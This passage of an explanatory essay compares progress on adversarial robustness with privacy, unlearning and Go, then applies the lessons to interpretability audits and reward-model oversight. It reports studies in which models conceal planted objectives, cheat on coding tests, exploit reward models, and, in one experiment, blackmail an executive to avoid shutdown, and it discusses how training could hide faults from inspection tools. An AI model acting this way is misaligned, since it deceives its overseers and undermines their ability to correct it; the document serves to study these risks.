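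Progress has continued since. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a corruption error of 19.6% for a model with seven billion parameters, about a fifth of AlexNet's. The model also scores 88.4% on ImageNet and 81.4% on ImageNetV2, a gap of seven points. Training data and method must matter a good deal as well as size, because EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters and a corruption error of 33.0%.

These scores may overstate the models' robustness. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures, so a model trained on it has already seen distortions like those in ImageNet-C. They suspect this partly explains CLIP's advantage on such tests. To check, they invented six distortions that rarely occur online, such as breaking a photograph into bent vertical strips, and tested 58 models and 19 people on a 16-class task.

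One large model that scored 99.8% on clean images fell to 51.2% on the strips and to 24.6% on photographs covered with stickers. Yet the best models matched or beat the best people on most of the six distortions, and did much better on three. The comparison favours the models a little, because Li and colleagues picked the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each distortion. Even so, people were far ahead of every model on this kind of test only a few years earlier.

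The improvement on corrupted images doesn't carry over to attacks. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which DINO, an ancestor of DINOv3, was more robust to corrupted images than conventionally trained networks but no more secure against adversarial examples. More data and better training made photographs of a foggy street easier to classify because many such photographs exist. An image designed to fool a particular model can't appear in that model's training data unless someone generates it during training.

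### Differential privacy

A trained model can reveal facts about the people in its training data, for example that a certain patient's record was part of a hospital's dataset. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined precisely what it would mean to prevent this. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

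$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, the results are almost equally likely with or without that person, so nobody can learn much from them about whether their record was included. The definition covers every dataset and every attacker, so it is a worst-case standard, as strict in form as any in adversarial robustness.

It took another ten years to get a practical way of training neural networks under this definition. Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published one in 2016. At each training step, the program does the following:

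1. It computes a separate gradient for each training example in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how far one example can move the model.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise and updates the model with the result.
4. It keeps a running total of how much privacy the training has used up.

The noise lowers accuracy. Abadi's team reached 73% on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon$ at 8, while a similar network trained without privacy reached about 80%. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind reached 81.4% with the same $\varepsilon$ and no outside data. That is still about 13 points below the undefended network on RobustBench. The best adversarially trained model loses less accuracy on ordinary images. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained privately from the start, and said it performed about as well as non-private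 models from five years earlier.

At these settings, the guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 lets one person's record change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^8$, or nearly 3,000, and the training method allows a small chance of exceeding that limit. A stricter setting needs more noise, which reduces accuracy further.

Progress in differential privacy was therefore difficult, but its results built on one another, which did not happen with image defences. Each method came with a proof, so later researchers could improve on it without first checking whether it worked. The privacy requirement is also easier to reconcile with accuracy. A classifier trained on 50,000 photographs hardly needs any single one to learn what cats look like, so limiting the influence of each reduces accuracy only moderately. A robust classifier, however, must ignore small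 changes to every pixel of the photograph it is classifying, and those pixels are its only evidence of what the photograph shows.

### Exact unlearning

Machine unlearning, in its original sense of removing a single training example, had the easiest start of these problems because deleting the example and retraining from scratch already worked. Researchers only had to find a way to do it with less computation. The term dates from 2015, and by 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues had published an exact method for neural networks that avoids full retraining.

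The method from Bourtoule's team splits the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each part and combines the networks' votes on every new image. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the network that was trained on it. With 20 equal parts, one deletion means retraining on at most 5% of the data. The saving shrinks as the number of deletions grows. After 20 random deletions, the expected share of networks that need retraining is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. On two small datasets, the team found that the method was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as retraining from scratch. Using more parts saves more work, but each network then learns from fewer examples and tends to be less accurate.

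That solution still works for single examples, but not for the whole subjects that developers of language models now want to remove. Rando and colleagues point out that a model could learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia articles without training on the novels, so there is no single item to delete. To check a deletion, researchers could once train a comparison model without the deleted data, but that is too expensive for a large language model. They also can't rely on questioning the model, because it may fail to produce a fact that is still stored in its parameters.

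### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

Go should be one of the best settings for achieving robustness. The rules define winning exactly, the opponent has a limited number of legal moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. Robustness may conflict with ordinary performance in image classification, but it doesn't in Go, because the whole task is to beat opponents.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest freely available program, running at a superhuman setting. Training the opponent took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Amateurs could beat the opponent, but it had learned to steer KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. Human experts could copy the approach, and it worked on several other leading programs.

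In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, tested three defences. They let the attacker query the program's network but not see its parameters, which is less access than image researchers usually assume. The table shows how the defended programs did against the 2022 opponent and against new opponents trained to beat them. A "visit" is one step of the program's search for its next move, so more visits mean a longer search.

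| Program | Win rate of the 2022 opponent | Win rate of a new opponent at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 97% at 4,096 visits | – |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on positions from known attacks | 0% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent at most | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% |

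KataGo's developer adopted the first defence in December 2022, starting some of the program's practice games from positions related to the attack. The share of these games was only 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original opponent completely, but Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents that beat the program again. One of them used a quite different strategy and won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo.

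For the second defence, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it, with 18% of KataGo's practice games played against the latest attacker. KataGo usually learned to beat the attackers it had met. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could practise against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo and without seeing any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder.

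The third experiment tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, the design that leading Go programs shared. The team trained a new program around a transformer instead, and it lost in much the same way, in 78% of games. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the new program was weaker. It needed about 32,768 visits to play at the level of top professionals, while KataGo is superhuman with as few as 64.

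More search made KataGo lose less often but didn't eliminate the losses. According to FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board*, one opponent beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, and in 27% at 65,536. The later version in the table had also trained on that opponent's positions, but it still lost most of its games to a new opponent.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more hopeful result. A network combining convolutional and transformer layers cut a known opponent's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the paper leaves other strategies to future work, and all three earlier defences also seemed to work until someone trained a new opponent.

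Go is another case of adversarial robustness, and researchers chose it to test whether capable systems would be robust, so it can't count as a second, independent failure. It does weaken two excuses for the poor record on images, that the difficulty comes only from an artificial limit on pixel changes and that it disappears once a system is better than people at its task. But few researchers have worked on defending Go programs, and they have had only a few years, so the results are little evidence of what 13,000 papers on the subject would achieve.

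### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The table compares the problems on four properties that might explain how much progress was made on each. The entries for demand are rough judgements because demand has no good measure.

| Problem | Standard | Formal definition | Help from larger models and more data | Commercial demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | average case | no, only benchmarks | large | strong | rapid gains, with no guarantee |
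| Differential privacy | worst case | yes, 2006 | some | moderate | a guarantee, at a cost in accuracy |
| Exact unlearning in classifiers | worst case | yes | little; retraining costs more | moderate | solved, at a cost in computation |
| Go against trained opponents | worst case | several proposed | some, from more search | weak | attacks harder but still successful |
| Small image changes | worst case | yes, 2013 | some, at a very high cost | weak | 44% to 74% robust accuracy since 2018 |

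Distribution shift was the most vaguely defined of the five problems, but it improved fastest. Developers improved their models for other reasons, and the better models were also more robust to ordinary disturbances. This can happen with an average-case problem because each new kind of photograph in the training data removes some failures, and the remaining failures matter only as often as they occur. Under a worst-case standard, an attacker can deliberately exploit any failure that remains.

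The two privacy problems show that a worst-case standard doesn't make a problem hopeless. A formal definition isn't enough to make a problem tractable, since Szegedy and colleagues defined adversarial examples exactly in 2013 and robustness remains unsolved. The privacy problems also had the advantage of crude solutions from the beginning. Retraining from scratch achieves exact unlearning, and enough noise makes any training procedure private. Researchers could start from these methods and reduce the computation or loss of accuracy they involved. Robustness has a crude solution too, a classifier that gives every image the same label, but it is useless, and nobody has found a way to improve it gradually into a classifier that is both robust and accurate on photographs.

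Therefore, if someone can already solve a new safety problem, even by a wildly impractical method, the history of privacy research is a better guide than the history of image defences. If success also means doing well on average, the history of research on distribution shift may be a better guide still.

Five hand-picked problems can't show how often reliability problems get solved. Well-known problems tend to be striking successes or failures, and Carlini drew his lesson from a field he knew well that had gone badly. The comparison supports the weaker claim that the speed of progress varies widely between problems and that adversarial robustness is among the slower ones.

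### Whether industry ever tried

Progress may also have been slow partly because hardly anyone needed a solution. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can rotate it or paste something over it, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original. Researchers knew this and treated robustness within that limit as a minimum standard, but a company whose customers weren't asking for that protection would be unlikely to pay for it or accept a less accurate product.

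Companies' behaviour largely fits this account. Carlini complained in 2024 that hardly anyone used the defences that did work. The best robust CIFAR-10 model has 366 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as DINOv3, so nobody has spent as much on robust image classifiers as companies now spend on ordinary vision models. Companies have strong reasons to prevent misuse of language models, which have become much harder to attack within a few years.

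Industry did try to solve the problem, however. DeepMind set the CIFAR-10 robustness record in October 2020 and again in March 2021, using networks that were very large for this purpose at the time. More money might have paid for a better method, but according to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, even unlimited computation would not have solved the problem with the known method.

Makers of spam and malware filters have had a strong incentive to stop evasion since at least 2004, but they still have to update their filters as attackers adapt. Conventional software has fared somewhat better under sustained demand for security. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that software security has clearly improved over time. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let a remote attacker take full control, but most attackers can no longer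 find one. Machine-learning systems, by contrast, were often easy to exploit when the paper appeared in 2023.

Weak demand probably explains why companies left working defences unused, and perhaps why the CIFAR-10 record has stood since 2024. It explains less well why so many defences failed even though researchers were trying to make them work. If customers had cared about robustness, image classifiers would probably be harder to fool today, but experience with software and spam gives little reason to think attackers would have run out of ways to fool them.

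## What the precedent implies for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. If they succeed, a developer could check a model for a hidden objective before it caused harm. The history of adversarial robustness gives reason for caution, because researchers can publish a tool that appears to work but doesn't, and because no existing tool can show that a model has no hidden faults. But it gives little reason to doubt that interpretability tools can find some faults, and auditors already use them on models with deliberately planted faults.

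### False successes

People can check an image classifier's answers against correct labels, but they have no such labels for explanations of the classifier, so a wrong explanation can look convincing for years.

Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision, are an early example. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. Everything a network has learned is in its parameters, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change. A second test compares the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, depended on neither the parameters nor the training data.

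*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test also had a weakness, because its result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Nobody knew what a correct map would look like, so researchers could dispute the test as well as the method.

Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to split a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading text) into separate features, such as "legal terminology". An autoencoder converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

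$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping few features active. The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in the model's activations that represents one feature. Researchers hope the features are the concepts the model uses, but the training objective doesn't measure whether they are.

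Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the 2018 idea to this method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and they scored how well the description predicted which words activated it. In many settings the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few words. A description such as "responds to the word *dog*" can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing about dogs.

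An influential 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders had already reported a similar check on a one-layer model, and the scores clearly separated the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found a larger difference in their smallest models than in their larger ones. A good result on a small model therefore did not guarantee the same result on the large models that safety researchers care about.

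In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point had 100 numbers and combined about 20 features out of a possible 3,200. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a good result. Three found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

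They also trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, while restricting some of the weights to random values or to values near them. These restricted versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Describing features automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
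| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Some of these versions were less random than the label "random" suggests. In one that did well on the first two tests, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting point, so training had plenty of room to adjust it. The results show that the usual scores aren't enough to validate an autoencoder's features, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that autoencoders can behave alike without having learned the same features.

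### Comparison with simpler methods

A tool can be useful even if nobody knows whether its features are the true ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the usefulness of sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising from a model's activations whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several standard methods, then repeated the process with autoencoders added to the options. They ended up choosing the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders also didn't help on average when training data were scarce or unbalanced. They did worse than ordinary logistic regression when training data were mislabelled, and often did worse on new kinds of text.

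Steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations, gave a similar result at first. *AxBench* (2025) reported that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Asking the model to mention a topic worked much better than activating the feature for that topic.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to autoencoders. They matched features to topics using posts that people had tagged by subject, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a way of retraining a model with relatively little compute, but not as well as prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and topics from each collection of posts, so someone who needs a particular topic may find no suitable feature. Still, their result shows that a careless test can make a method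 look worse than it is, whereas careless tests of image defences mostly made the defences look better than they were.

Research on autoencoders otherwise closely resembles research on image defences. Researchers measured success with convenient scores, and a comparison with the simplest alternative removed much of the apparent benefit. They also published few failures, so others had little warning. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies in which autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task.

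However, the correction came sooner for sparse autoencoders, which became popular for language models in 2023. By early 2025, several teams had published serious doubts about them. The tests were also fairly easy to run. Korznikov and colleagues could train each autoencoder in about 12 hours on one chip, while researchers who retested image defences often had to rebuild them first.

### Tests with a known answer

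Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that these systems scored such recipes higher, and it concealed this reason. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams discovered the objective.

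An exercise with human teams is hard to repeat because participants can't take part again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the researchers had trained the models not to confess. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it had one other tool. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right.

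| Additional tool | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% with automatic prompts |
| User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% with automatic prompts |
| Prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% with automatic prompts |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
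| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from the model's text. Tools that used its internals did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in some individual cases. For example, when one group of models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two text-based tools.

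Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received milder training against confession. Across all tools, the agent found 51.3% of these behaviours. The rate fell to 22.2% for the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had received stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that tested its tool only on the easiest models would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

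Sometimes the tool worked but the agent misread the result. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found a feature for programming-problem formats, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might use the same tools better, so these percentages partly measure Haiku 4.5's skill as the agent.

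Another shared benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tests narrower claims about how models work. It compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method finds the components a model needs for a task. The other tests how well it finds where the model stores a particular piece of information, by changing the information there and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better on the second part than individual neurons, but a method trained with labelled examples did better than both. Mueller and colleagues say the results increase their confidence that the field has made real progress.

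Other teams then improved on those methods in a shared competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports gains from combining several methods for finding components, and from using more flexible, non-linear methods for locating information. Robustness researchers also had standard benchmarks, which reduced false successes among the defences they covered. MIB may do the same for claims about well-understood tasks, but success on those tasks doesn't show that a method can find a hidden objective.

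### Reading a model's unspoken words

The most promising recent result comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ of the model, they measured how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ affects the model's final layer, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

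$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the model's own output step converts the result into a ranked list of words. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to output certain words from the details of one text.

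Researchers tried the J-lens on the model from Marks's auditing exercise, which had a hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older tool, showed neither word in the model with the objective.

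A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to answer. It showed almost no such words for a comparison model. But the words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before the later training that taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect the documents rather than a plan to cheat. Both models had been trained on such documents, and in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, models trained this way were the easiest to audit.

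Gurnee and colleagues also knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have seen "reward" and "bias" listed among ordinary words like "chat" and "assistant", and would have had to notice that they mattered.

A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the lens detects something the model uses. Researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the test. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and similar words from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180. Reading the words alone could not have shown that they affected the model's behaviour.

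Most of these experiments used Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect. But people can test the method on other models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one.

### Finding a fault and proving there are none

An auditor needs only one convincing example to show that a model has a fault. Other people can often confirm the fault without trusting the interpretability tool that found it, for instance by asking the model for recipes and counting how often it adds chocolate. A tool that misses half of all faults is still worth using if it finds some that no other method finds.

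Using several imperfect tools can also reveal faults that one alone would miss. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, auditors using ordinary chat discovered in 17 of 64 attempts that a model deferred to users who were wrong. With results from Petri, a program that tests models in longer conversations, they succeeded in 41. For a model that cared strongly about animal welfare, they succeeded in 60 attempts with chat alone and 37 with Petri's results. If the two approaches failed independently, auditors who tried both separately would find the first behaviour about 74% of the time and the second about 97%. Combining weak image defences added little because attackers could adapt to the combination, but a fault doesn't adapt to a combination of auditing tools if nobody has trained the model to evade them.

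To show that a model has no hidden fault, an auditor would have to rule out every input that might trigger one and every form it might take inside the model. This is the same difficulty as ruling out every permitted change to an image. A clean audit only lowers the probability of a fault. If $p$ is the probability before the audit and $d$ is the share of faults the audit detects, the probability after a clean result is

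$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+1-p}$$

Suppose one model in five has a hidden fault and the audit never reports a fault in a sound model. If the audit detects 58% of faults, as the best tool in AuditBench did, passing it lowers the probability that a model has a hidden fault from 20% to about 9.5%. At the 22% detection rate for the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 16%. To get it below 1%, the audit would have to detect at least 96% of faults.

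Researchers can measure $d$ only for faults they have thought of and know how to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. The detection rate for real faults could therefore be lower than measured, by an unknown amount.

The problem becomes worse if developers train a model until an interpretability tool stops reporting faults. Training then rewards any change that avoids a warning, including one that hides the fault from the tool without removing it. Image defences faced similar pressure from attackers who searched for inputs the defences would miss. Developers can avoid some of this pressure by using a tool only to audit finished models. A tool that monitors a deployed model for jailbreaks still faces this pressure, because users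 will keep changing their requests until one gets through.

Gurnee and colleagues are similarly cautious about the J-lens. They recommend it for flagging conversations for human review, but they don't claim that monitoring it would detect all misaligned behaviour. A model can carry out well-practised tasks without using the representations that the lens reads, so a bad habit might become automatic and no longer be detectable with the lens. The lens also misses some concepts that have no single-word name.

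### Forecasts and results

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop progress in AI but that people can still steer it. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027, according to Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025). He also hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

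The first deadline is close, and the published results don't yet meet it. The best tool in AuditBench found 58% of the planted behaviours with ten guesses per model, which is arguably "most" but hardly reliable. That tool also worked by prompting the model rather than by looking inside it. The J-lens has since improved the prospects, although Anthropic has mainly demonstrated it on selected cases and hasn't published the share of unknown faults it would find. The five-to-ten-year forecast remains open.

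The following month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model by its internal mechanisms, had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, and they blamed a flawed basic assumption. They pointed out that Google DeepMind researchers had decided in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

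Later tests largely support their doubts about sparse autoencoders, but their wider claim looks too strong as of late 2026. The blackmail experiment showed that a model's recognition of a test affected its behaviour, which the researchers could not have established from its answers alone. But getting this far took years, and one useful tool doesn't show that researchers will eventually understand whole models.

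Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the study of 113 classification tasks, took a middle position in 2025. In his post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he disputes the argument that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, which he says he once accepted. Of these forecasts, his has held up best. Tools have found some planted faults, but their developers don't claim the tools would find them all.

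Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, has argued since 2023 that interpretability tools should face adversarial tests, such as whether they help people find planted flaws. The auditing exercises do much of what he asked for. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models to resist questioning, which made the behaviours harder to find. But they trained the models not to confess, rather than to evade each tool in turn. The two models with planted faults had not been trained to evade the J-lens either, because researchers had built both for earlier studies. The closest equivalent to an adaptive attack would be to train a model to keep its hidden objective while producing an innocent list of words under the J-lens. Until someone tries this, the J-lens is like an image defence that has withstood only the standard attacks.

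### Which expectations should change

The robustness record should make people more sceptical of a new interpretability tool whose developers report only how plausible its explanations look. Comparisons with a random model and with simple prompting take little effort and would have exposed many of the problems with sparse autoencoders. The record should also lower hopes of certifying an advanced model as safe by inspecting it, particularly if its developers have trained it against the inspection tool. After a decade of work, researchers still cannot make image classifiers completely reliable against small changes to photographs, where they at least know what a fault looks like.

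The precedent gives much less reason to expect slow progress on tools that find some faults. Work on privacy moved faster partly because researchers began with crude methods that already worked. Auditors have a crude method too. Talking to a model revealed 35.5% of the behaviours in AuditBench, and each new tool only has to improve on that. Larger models may also help by using the auditing tools more skilfully. Companies have a reason to pay for this work, since they want to find embarrassing faults before their customers do.

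The curve that relates robustness papers to accuracy can't predict how quickly these tools will improve. AuditBench has results for only one date, so there is no trend to extend yet. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, so other teams can repeat the tests with newer tools and start to measure a trend. They will also need models with new hidden behaviours, or developers may build tools that are good at finding only the 14 they already know.

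## What the precedent implies for oversight of AI systems

Oversight means using people or other models to judge an AI system's outputs, in training or in use. It is more closely related to adversarial examples than most safety problems are, because the overseer is often a learned model too. When a developer trains a system to score well with such an overseer, the training searches for outputs that the overseer wrongly approves. Researchers have measured the resulting damage since 2022 and found ways to reduce it, but nobody has eliminated it. Developers have some advantages over people who defend image classifiers, mainly because they control how often a system can test its overseer.

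### Training against a learned judge

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. The company then trains the chatbot, known as the policy, to write answers that score highly.

The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some bad answers. If the policy happens to produce one, training makes similar answers more common. This is much like an attacker following a gradient towards an image classifier's mistakes, although nobody intends it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* therefore rates the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF. It rates the risk lower for imitation learning, in which a model copies human examples and is not rewarded much for fooling a judge, but notes that this method is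 limited to around human performance.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise a policy against a reward model before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the gold one.

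They measured optimisation by how far the policy's answers had moved from those of the original policy. If $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the distance is $d=\sqrt{KL}$. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The true score, as judged by the gold model, follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad KL=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

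In reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, it follows

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ the harm that builds up later. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ in best-of-$n$ sampling.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
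| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks when the reward model is used to select the best of 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, the selected one gets an even higher score from the reward model, but a third of the improvement in the true score is lost.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the later harm to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, though the team compared only two policy sizes.

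The team chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Few claims about image defences faced a test like this. But the team caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can. They also assumed that the gold model was right, whereas real people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good.

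### What reduces the damage

Developers can collect new comparisons during training and use them to correct the reward model. If they do this in $k$ equal stages, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts that the final true score rises by $\beta d\ln k$. A second stage adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) broadly fit this pattern of shrinking gains. Over-optimisation fell with each round of retraining, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

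More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best attainable improvement depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted divergence $K$. Leaving out constants, they found

$$\text{improvement}\propto\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$$

The logarithm comes from a simple model in which the quality of each answer is a random draw from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest, so at best the developer can pick the best of those $2M$. The best of many normal draws is only slightly better than the best of a few.

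The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula predicts that this 500-fold increase raises the attainable improvement by 40%, and that another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would raise it by only 22%. The formula fitted the experiments well, but a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human judges or by training a policy.

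Other researchers have applied adversarial training to the reward model itself. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a program that searches for answers that score highly but are probably poor. The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, trained a new reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds their attack stopped working, so they stopped training. Many image defences that were later broken had also withstood their developers' own attacks, so someone else needs to design a new attack for this reward model.

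*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that hardened reward models produced better chatbots, even when hardening made the reward models slightly worse at predicting ordinary preferences. The usual measure of a reward model's quality, its accuracy at predicting preferences, can therefore miss what matters most when a policy trains against it.

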